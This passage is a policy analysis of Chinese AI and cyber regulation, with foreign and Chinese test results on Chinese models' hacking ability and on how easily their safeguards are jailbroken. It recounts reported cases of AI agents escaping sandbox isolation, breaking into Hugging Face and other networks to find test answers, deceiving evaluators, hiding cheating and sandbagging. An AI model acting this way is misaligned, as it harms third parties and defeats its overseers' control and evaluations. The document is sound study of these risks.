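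Under Article 25, a tester needs approval from the authorities or authorisation from the sector's regulator or the network's operator, so a bank could still hire a firm to probe its systems. But the tester would have to notify the police five working days in advance, which would inconvenience a human team and seriously hinder a bank that wants to run an AI scanner every night. Because attackers won't give notice, the rule could easily slow defenders more than the attackers it is meant to control.

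The bill has moved slowly. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* lists it as a backup project in every annual legislative plan from 2021 to 2025, and as "planned" in February 2026. The legislature's August session considered ten bills, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), and the bill is not among the ten described in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) doesn't name it among the laws adopted on 6 November. It was most likely still a draft in December 2026.

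### A general AI law and rules on agents

China has no comprehensive AI law, and the government has not published a draft of one. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported in March that the legislature would "step up research" on the subject. In May the State Council said it planned to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a proposal by scholars that foreign readers sometimes mistake for a bill.

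A revision of the rules on internet information services is further along. The CAC published a draft on 3 July 2026 and accepted comments until 2 August, according to CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). As an administrative regulation, it would rank above the CAC's own measures. The draft covers "intelligent information services" as well as websites and apps, and would forbid people to support others' illegal acts. The provisions CCTV describes in detail are about rumours, online abuse and fake accounts.

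The government has written more about agents, in documents that differ in legal force. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a guideline that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first systematic Chinese treatment of agents as a separate subject. The guideline defines an agent by its ability to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) lists the guideline's four areas, with technical foundations and standards first and security second. A guideline of this kind directs officials' work, and a company can't be fined simply for departing from it.

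The industry ministry's notice of 6 November 2026 has more force, because phones need the ministry's approval before they can connect to public networks. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the ministry will add risk assessment and refine device tests. Makers must manage what agents have permission to do, how they communicate and how they carry out tasks. App developers will be able to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

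The limits on permissions could help prevent autonomous attacks, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention the agent's hacking ability. Because the notice applies to devices, it doesn't cover an agent running on a rented server. The mandatory standard on agents, which is still being drafted, is more likely to include a test of attack behaviour.

### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent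 misuse.

The controls are poorly suited to stopping hackers. A foreign criminal could still use a Chinese model through its website, or download one that is already public. The controls would matter more for a company that wants to install an unreleased model in a data centre abroad, where Chinese authorities couldn't easily inspect it.

Although the list is still a draft, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear from the list's broad categories and stated aim whether any of the 23 entries depends on a model's ability to attack networks.

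### Does any binding rule depend on cyber capability?

A rule of this type would take effect once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network without help. The developer would have to secure the weights, inform a regulator or delay the release, even if nobody had misused the model. The claim that China has no such rule is common in comparisons with Western law, so it is worth testing.

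The ban on intrusion tools is the best counter-evidence among the statutes in force. It binds everyone, carries prison sentences, and under the 2011 interpretation depends partly on what a tool can do. But whether a model is legal under the ban has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A weak model trained to write phishing emails and sold to criminals is illegal, while a far stronger general model that can find flaws professionals have missed is legal as long as its developer doesn't knowingly help an attacker.

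Filing is another candidate, since a CAC official worried about a model's hacking ability could presumably delay the filing. But the duty to file depends on a service's potential influence on the public. The provider of a hacking model for a few hundred corporate clients might therefore never need to file, even though the provider of a mediocre chatbot with a million users would.

*人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), published in January by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes Chinese AI oversight as a chain of algorithm filing, safety assessment and enforcement campaigns. For tests of dangerous capability levels, its examples are the voluntary policies of OpenAI and other American organisations. It advises Chinese companies to set their own criteria for frontier risks, which suggests that no regulator had set them.

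The claim therefore holds for general-purpose models served or released inside China. It is less certain for exports, because a single entry on the October list could make it false. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a provider that knows about a hacker and does nothing is already breaking Chinese law, whatever its model can do.

Article 15 of the cybercrime bill could end the protection that the word "specifically" gives general models under the present law. The article omits that word and would require anyone who makes, sells or provides software "with the function of intruding into or controlling computer information systems" to register it with the authorities and record the real identity of every buyer and user. Read literally, it would cover a coding agent that can break into servers. Such an agent's weights could hardly be published, because the developer can't record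 who uses each copy. The ministry may have meant to cover only conventional hacking software. The article also sets no minimum level of ability, so even a student's simple password-guessing script would have to be registered.

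## Tests of Chinese models for cyberattack capability

Neither China's binding rules nor version 2.0 of TC260's framework sets a threshold for a model's hacking ability. A Shanghai laboratory and its partner organisation have proposed a voluntary one. Most of the detailed scores for Chinese models come from abroad, chiefly from the American government. These scores have risen fast. By August 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind the best American models at cyber tasks.

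### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is separate from TC260's framework, though both have an edition numbered 2.0. In the Shanghai framework, a red line marks an outcome that developers should not accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had proposed yellow lines seven months earlier and suggested that models below them would need only basic testing.

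On paper, a model near a yellow line calls for stronger protection and more oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Cyber offence has its own red lines, as do biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes two ways a model can increase the risk of cyberattacks. In "uplift", the model helps a person carry out attacks that would otherwise be too difficult for them. In "autonomy", the model carries out a whole attack itself, from studying the target to reaching the goal. Both are still misuse if a person ordered the attack.

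Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes some judgement. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommend weighing four things together: where people will deploy the model, who or what could cause harm with it, what it can do, and how much damage society can absorb. Under this framework, an open-weight model crosses a threshold when the first three together could lead to more damage than society can absorb.

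If a company has a model that can break into a badly maintained server, the risk may be acceptable when the company offers it only to identified security firms and monitors their use. If the company publishes the weights, the risk may become unacceptable because anyone can use the same model unobserved. If hospitals then become much better at patching their servers, the same release might be acceptable. This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the assessor, who will often work for the company that wants to release the model.

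### The Shanghai evaluations

The 2025 companion report argues that a test of autonomy should cover a complete attack in a realistic setting with defences, because a model must also adapt to obstacles. The laboratory concluded that none of the models it evaluated crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. That finding was reasonable reassurance in July 2025, but it provides little information about the much stronger models of 2026.

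The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), came out in February. The laboratory added 17 difficult scenarios to its cyber benchmark, PACEbench, which now has 32 environments. It also developed a method that pits attacking and defending AI against each other to repair flaws automatically. This round of testing also came before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the three Chinese models that have worried foreign testers most.

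Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says the platform is needed because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks, while one-off outside tests can't show a trend. The platform puts American and Chinese models on the same scale, so it could also serve as a check on the American government's tests.

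### What companies promise and publish

China's AI Industry Alliance published voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They cover risk management, transparency, research on frontier safety, and the security of models, data and infrastructure. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of how they were carrying out the commitments, on subjects such as safety teams, emergency response and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Li Qiang, a legal scholar, describes the disclosures in Tsinghua University's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of six essays on misuse of AI by non-state actors.

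A company can describe in detail how its red team searches for dangerous abilities without saying whether it found any. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the evaluations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results on cyber benchmarks or on safeguards.

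Z.ai said much more about its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

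The company also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ledger is useful to the projects' maintainers, but it is weak evidence about danger because a count of flaws doesn't show how many an attacker could use.

Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access, in which vetted security partners got access first, broader access followed, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. Three of the document's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the account is partly a company's description of its own conduct. Outside tests of the published weights were less favorable.

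### How capable the models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It measures capability (how far a model gets with a cyber task) separately from compliance (whether the model helps with malicious requests). A weak model that helps with every request may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses half of them, so one measurement can't replace the other.

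The table gives capability scores from four rounds of testing, with the best American score that CAISI reported for the same test.

| Chinese model | Test | Score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | CVE-Bench, known flaws in real software | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Cybench, problems from hacking competitions | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CTF-Archive, harder problems of the same kind | 32%, estimated from a sample | 71% |
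| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | ExploitBench, flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Simulated company network, 32 steps | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |

CAISI also combines the results of many tests into one estimate of ability, using a statistical method from school examinations. In CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a model with ability θ has probability p = σ(θ − δ) of succeeding at a task with difficulty δ, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Across five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

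CAISI then compares the Chinese model with earlier American ones and expresses the gap in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

The simulated network comes from a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It has about 20 machines, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters because an attacker who can make ten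 attempts needs only one to succeed.

Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, where it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The most capable models gained full control in an average of 20. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the same comparison but 21.4 per cent in the results CAISI had published two weeks earlier, so gaps of two or three points on this test probably mean little.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in August the American government called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading US systems. Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's own Mythos model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage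 attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

All three results are consistent with Chinese models lagging American ones by around four months. GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. It falls far short of GPT-6 Astra, mostly because GPT-6 Astra is newer.

### How readily they comply

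In an early test of compliance, reported in CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test but failed a more realistic one. CAISI first gave it 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model works step by step on a real flaw without any mention of crime, and it refused none of them.

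The model seems to have learned to recognise malicious wording more than dangerous tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from a developer following GB/T 45654, which requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer the rest. However, CAISI did not test this explanation, and the developer of a general-purpose coding model would have commercial reasons to make it behave the same way.

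The safeguards of other Chinese models were also weak. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the joint British and American test. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Irregular saw no refusals from the model. Despite Z.ai's two-week delay, the published model's safeguards do not hold up against a determined user.

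### Can a rival government's tests be trusted?

An obvious problem with the American tests is that CAISI, given its political position, could choose tests that make Chinese models look bad. The White House's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its DeepSeek evaluation also scored them on how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. When CAISI published that evaluation, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates".

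CAISI's comparison of compliance also favours American models, because it tests them with the filters their developers add for public use. It downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might apply on their own services. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services could give different results. This setup is unfair as a comparison of products, but it is the right way to test what a criminal can get, since criminals can download the weights too.

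Anyone with enough computing power can check most of CAISI's capability results by downloading the models' weights and repeating the public tests. Carnegie Mellon University, not the government, developed ExploitBench. CAISI's private tests are harder to check. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. DeepSeek's own selection of tests put the model only about two months behind American ones.

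CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Other testers agree with CAISI on capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan and Britain are American allies and Anthropic sells a competing product, so none of these testers is neutral. But Z.ai, which had no reason to support its rivals' claims, itself said that the model was good enough at hacking to justify a delay.

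### What a test can show about an open-weight model

A good refusal score gives little assurance about a model that anyone can modify. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Most criminals wouldn't need to do this, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. TC260 described this danger of "malicious models" in 2025. CAISI therefore treats its compliance results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model.

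Capability scores are more informative, but they are not an upper limit either, because an attacker could train the model further on hacking or give it better tools. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retrain their own model for harm before release and measure the most harmful version they can produce. CAISI did not test any versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. This probably made little difference on the exploit tasks, because the model wasn't refusing them.

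Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for concern should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. They would still allow full release if even a maliciously retrained version posed an acceptable risk, and they ask developers to compare a new model with what attackers can already get. Because this comparison can justify a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, they also recommend reviewing the accumulated risk. A developer that learns only after release that a model belongs in the red zone can't recall the copies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the same point about defenders, who can use the months between a closed model's release and that of its open equivalent to fix their systems, but permanently lose that window once the open weights are released.

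Test scores can also overstate the danger. The simulated company network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included an attack path, so success shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory despite instructions not to, so some correct answers may reflect recall more than skill.

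These cyber tests all measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack, not how often an agent with an innocent task would start an attack by itself. The nearest evidence on that is indirect. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents had independently escaped its operators' control.

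### Chinese scholars on non-state actors

The Tsinghua collection, published in March 2026, takes misuse by terrorists and criminals seriously and mostly avoids blaming open models as such. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published it, argues that the choice between open and closed is too crude, because closed models concentrate power and people misuse them too. Xiao would have developers decide which abilities are safe to publish, test for misuse by non-experts before release, and delay releasing the weights where safety research isn't ready. Much of Xiao's evidence about models comes from OpenAI, the RAND Corporation and the *International AI Safety Report* rather than from Chinese tests.

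Other contributors disagree about where the main danger lies. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University emphasises that open models and commercial services give small groups a cheap means of attack, and proposes a binding convention with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models. Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the worst risks often come less from a model's abilities than from weak law enforcement and poor coordination between countries. On that view, a benchmark score is only part of the assessment, and Tse and colleagues treat it in much the same way. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants developers to remain responsible for supervising open models after release, which would be hard once copies are running on private computers.

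Xiao's proposal gives programming help as an example of an ability that developers could release openly, and reserves restrictions for models with proven abilities in advanced deception or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later tests expose a gap in this proposal, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are coding models whose programming skill also makes them useful to hackers. A developer following Xiao's examples could publish either one without restriction.

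## Version 3.0 (September 2026): cyberattack risk as a category of its own

In the 2024 framework, TC260 gave cyberattacks one entry and part of another. Version 3.0 has a separate category for them, section 2.2.3, with three entries. These cover attack skills spreading to more people, defences falling behind, and AI agents that start attacks by themselves.

The entry on agents is the most important change. All of TC260's earlier writing about attacks using AI assumed that a person wanted the attack. In a well-documented case in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while taking a test, although nobody wanted them to.

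### The balance between attack and defence

In the preface, TC260 attributes the new emphasis to advances in AI. Models have become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, and AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Attacks that use AI have therefore become more automated, larger and more intelligent, and TC260 expects them to reshape the traditional balance between attackers and defenders. It also warns that the danger is spreading from computer networks to the physical world, and that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself.

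Defenders were already at a disadvantage because they have to protect every machine, while an attacker needs only one way in. But finding it used to take skilled people a lot of time, which limited how many targets they could attack. An AI agent that does the searching removes much of this limit, and defenders may still need people to read the alerts and install the patches.

Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a commentary for Legal Daily, calls this an imbalance between attack and defence. Agents can scan for flaws, try passwords and write phishing emails without getting tired, while defenders still depend on human labour. Zhao presents the imbalance as typical of agents that get out of control, but the examples fit ordinary misuse at least as well, since a criminal could use an agent for the same tasks.

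| Entry | Who decides to attack | What TC260 warns of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2.3(a), spread of attack capability | A person | Complex attacks by people with little skill, and autonomous cyber weapons |
| 2.2.3(b), lagging defences | Not specified | The failure of defences that rely on fixed rules, and an uneven balance of cyber capabilities |
| 2.2.3(c), autonomous cyberattacks | An agent with a legitimate task | Large incidents that come without warning |

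### Attacks in plain language

In 2.2.3(a), TC260 says an attacker can carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language. Version 1.0 listed separate tasks that AI could speed up, such as cracking passwords and writing malicious code, but the attacker might still have needed to know how to combine them. An agent can now do some of the combining. In the 2026 tests, Kimi K3 got through an entire simulated company network in one of its ten attempts, which supports TC260's claim.

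Version 3.0 also brings back cyber weapons, which TC260 had probably cut from the entry on dual-use items in 2025. TC260 now warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The 2024 wording about non-experts applied, on a strict reading, only to physical weapons. The 2026 entry starts with the lower technical threshold and treats cyber weapons as the most serious result of it, so it more clearly covers a beginner who releases one.

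The new entry is narrower, however, in the harm it mentions. It refers only to the stability and security of network systems, whereas the 2024 entry on dual-use items mentioned national and economic security. It still sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

The entry doesn't mention open-weight models either, but TC260 discusses them under 2.1.1(b), which is about unreliable safeguards. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy at once. This describes the problem more clearly than the 2025 warning about "malicious models", because it explains why an ordinary software update won't solve it.

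TC260 criticises closed models in the same entry, saying that their developers set the rules alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users can't adjust them to their own situation. Some of this criticism is fair. For example, a hospital's security team might find that a commercial model refuses to help analyse a piece of malware, and would have no way to change the setting.

### Defences that fall behind

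TC260 warns in 2.2.3(b) that protection based on fixed rules and samples could suffer "structural failure". Antivirus programs check files against samples of known malware, and firewalls apply rules written in advance. These defences have much less to compare an attack with if the attacker's AI rewrites the malware for every victim and changes its approach whenever something blocks it.

TC260 adds that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of cyber capabilities, but does not say who is ahead. People in the Chinese security industry had been much more direct at a conference in June. *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, describes their alarm at Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had joined Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others in Project Glasswing, which uses the model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Ma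 describes the project as protecting the United States and its allies.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told Ma that China risked a second period of "one-way transparency", presumably meaning that foreigners would see weaknesses in Chinese systems that Chinese defenders could not. Zhou wanted China to have its own Mythos. At the same conference, Chinese security firms, technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure launched a joint programme whose name roughly means "Bedrock Shield".

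According to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Zhou also said that Mythos had made finding flaws about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth of what it had been. Zhou's company sells security products, so these numbers deserve some scepticism. The gap with Mythos also looked smaller by the time TC260 published version 3.0, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's test of how well models write attacks.

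The underlying worry is still reasonable, because if one group of companies can find and fix flaws months before everyone else, attackers who later get similar models will target the companies that haven't fixed theirs. Wu Hequan, an engineer quoted by Economic Daily, thinks the usual approach of responding to each attack as it happens will be too slow against many agents attacking together. He wants defenders to use AI to predict attacks and respond automatically.

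### An attack that nobody ordered

In 2.2.3(c), TC260 describes an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, "spontaneously" forms an intention to attack, and then carries out the attack itself. Whether or not a program can intend anything, the practical meaning is that the idea of attacking comes from the agent's own reasoning and was not in the user's request.

This is no longer misuse. When the repair agent in the earlier example breaks into a supplier's server, there is no criminal whose account the provider could close.

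A box attached to the entry explains how the danger arises. Developers and users give agents permission to access networks, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its working environment and the real-time monitoring are all inadequate, strange reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. The repair agent already has the network access it needs, so once it decides to break in, it can do so without any human action.

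The entry also connects hacking to loss of control in a way that version 1.0 did not. In 2024, TC260 warned that AI might become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. An agent could carry out a cyberattack autonomously without doing any of this, if it broke into someone else's computer to finish its task. That makes loss of control a more ordinary engineering problem, which a company could face soon.

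TC260 describes the underlying behaviour in entry 2.1.1(d), on models that depart from what people expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. Entry 2.1.1(d) covers such behaviour in general, while 2.2.3(c) covers one possible result for the owners of other computers. For example, a model that hides its abilities on a test falls under 2.1.1(d) even if it attacks no one.

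Hidden abilities also matter for the capability tests discussed in the previous section, because a low hacking score is less reassuring if the model can recognise a test and deliberately do worse. TC260 says more generally that such behaviour puts the validity of safety evaluations, among other things, in doubt.

Loss of control now appears in all three of the framework's classes of risk. It is an inherent risk in entry 2.1.1(d) and an application risk in 2.2.3(c), and TC260's introduction to the classes lists AI that escapes human control among the derivative risks. This is better than leaving it at the end of the list, because the people who train models, run agents and make policy can each find a version of the problem that concerns them. However, TC260 also organises its technical countermeasures by class. A break-in by an agent could belong under any of the three headings, and the 2024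 table showed how badly measures can fit a risk when they are chosen by its heading.

In the principles at the start of version 3.0, TC260 also names agents that get out of control as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses that keep AI under human control. It wants active study of shared norms on "catastrophic risks" from AI, a term it doesn't define there. TC260 may have carried that sentence over from version 2.0 in 2025, where Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern about loss of control. Because the sentence only calls for norms to be studied, it gives companies nothing to comply with yet.

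### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and exchanged messages through unauthorised channels. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

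The models were looking for answers to the test. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during it. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort, but none of this improved their test scores. One agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

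Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and tighter alignment requirements.

The case fits TC260's entry closely but not perfectly. The test was legitimate and nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but the assigned task was itself a hacking task, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse. An agent that attacks a real target instead of a practice one departs less from its task than an agent that was supposed to repair an accounting program and attacks a company instead. The incident is therefore strong evidence that current agents can carry out an autonomous attack on a well-known company,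 but much weaker evidence about how often an agent with an unrelated job would start one.

In the box beside entry 2.1.1(d), TC260 seems to allude to the incident without naming either company. Citing "industry reports", it mentions models that used flaws or configuration errors to escape isolation and break into real outside systems in order to improve their test results. This matches OpenAI's account well, but TC260 may also have had other cases in mind. In *创新谈丨防范AI网络攻击，规则与技术要“两手抓”*, a commentary for Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (2026) notes that after the July incident Anthropic found its own models had broken into several companies' networks during security tests.

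### How Chinese commentators used the incident

Chinese commentators freely named the companies. Hu counts more than 20 reported cases in 2026 of AI getting out of control and attacking other people's systems. The commentary names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of them American. Hu criticises OpenAI for weak barriers, slow detection and late notification, and cites a second case, in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website in June. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

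Hu recommends that companies get better at preventing, monitoring and reporting such incidents, and that countries set up ways to notify each other and investigate together. These measures would fill a gap. Australia learned of the June intrusion about three months late, and the Chinese incident-reporting rules described earlier put the duty to report mainly on the organisation whose network is harmed.

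*Who's watching the machines?* (2026), a commentary in Beijing Review, argues that the AI industry should put security first and that no country can build an effective defence alone. It also discusses the July break-in alongside AI-powered drones in the war in Ukraine and an American military strike in Venezuela that reportedly used AI. This confuses the issue, since people ordered those attacks and the break-in is alarming because nobody ordered it.

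Beijing Review also says that "Chinese AI security technology" neutralised the incident, which is exaggerated but partly true. Hugging Face did use a Chinese model, running on its own machines, in its response, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported. Hu identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and says it let the defenders match the attackers' speed. But OpenAI's statement credits Hugging Face's own security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion.

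In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks. The skill that worried the American testers also helped defenders in a real emergency, which is an argument for open models that the test scores don't show. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a similar argument when he called for "broad access to AI for every defender", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

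A Chinese broadcast report, *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), links the incident directly to version 3.0. It also covers a brief on the case, published on 21 September, in which a United Nations scientific panel found that the agents had deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in the report that people can now investigate real cases of risks they used to explore through scenarios.

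Zeng Yi of Renmin University gives the most careful explanation in the broadcast. Zeng thinks the AI had learned unacceptable ways of solving problems from human examples online, had not been trained well enough to avoid them, and did not mean to hurt anyone. Zeng also thinks better guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most such cases, and wants neutral third parties to look for problems that companies miss. Liu Dian of Fudan University describes the test as an exercise between attacking and defending agents, but in OpenAI's account the models were supposed to exploit practice software and had no opponent.

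### What the countermeasures would stop

The broadcast report describes three of the measures TC260 proposes for agents. Companies should require a person to approve high-risk operations at key points, give each agent a unique identity with its own credentials, and grant only the permissions a task needs. These measures work quite differently against an agent that goes wrong than against a person who wants to attack someone.

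| Measure | An agent repairing a program is about to enter a supplier's server | A user tells an agent to attack a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of high-risk operations | Could prevent the break-in, if the person understands what they are approving | Little help if the attacker is the one who approves |
| Unique identity for each agent | Helps investigators trace the break-in | Helps only if the attacker uses a service that enforces it |
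| Permissions limited to the task | Could prevent the break-in | Little help if the attacker sets the permissions |

The measures are clearly better against autonomous attacks than the "circuit breakers and one-click control" of version 2.0, because they can take effect before the agent does any damage. The July incident also shows their limits, since OpenAI had restricted its models' internet access and the models found a way around the restriction. Limits on permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in that software.

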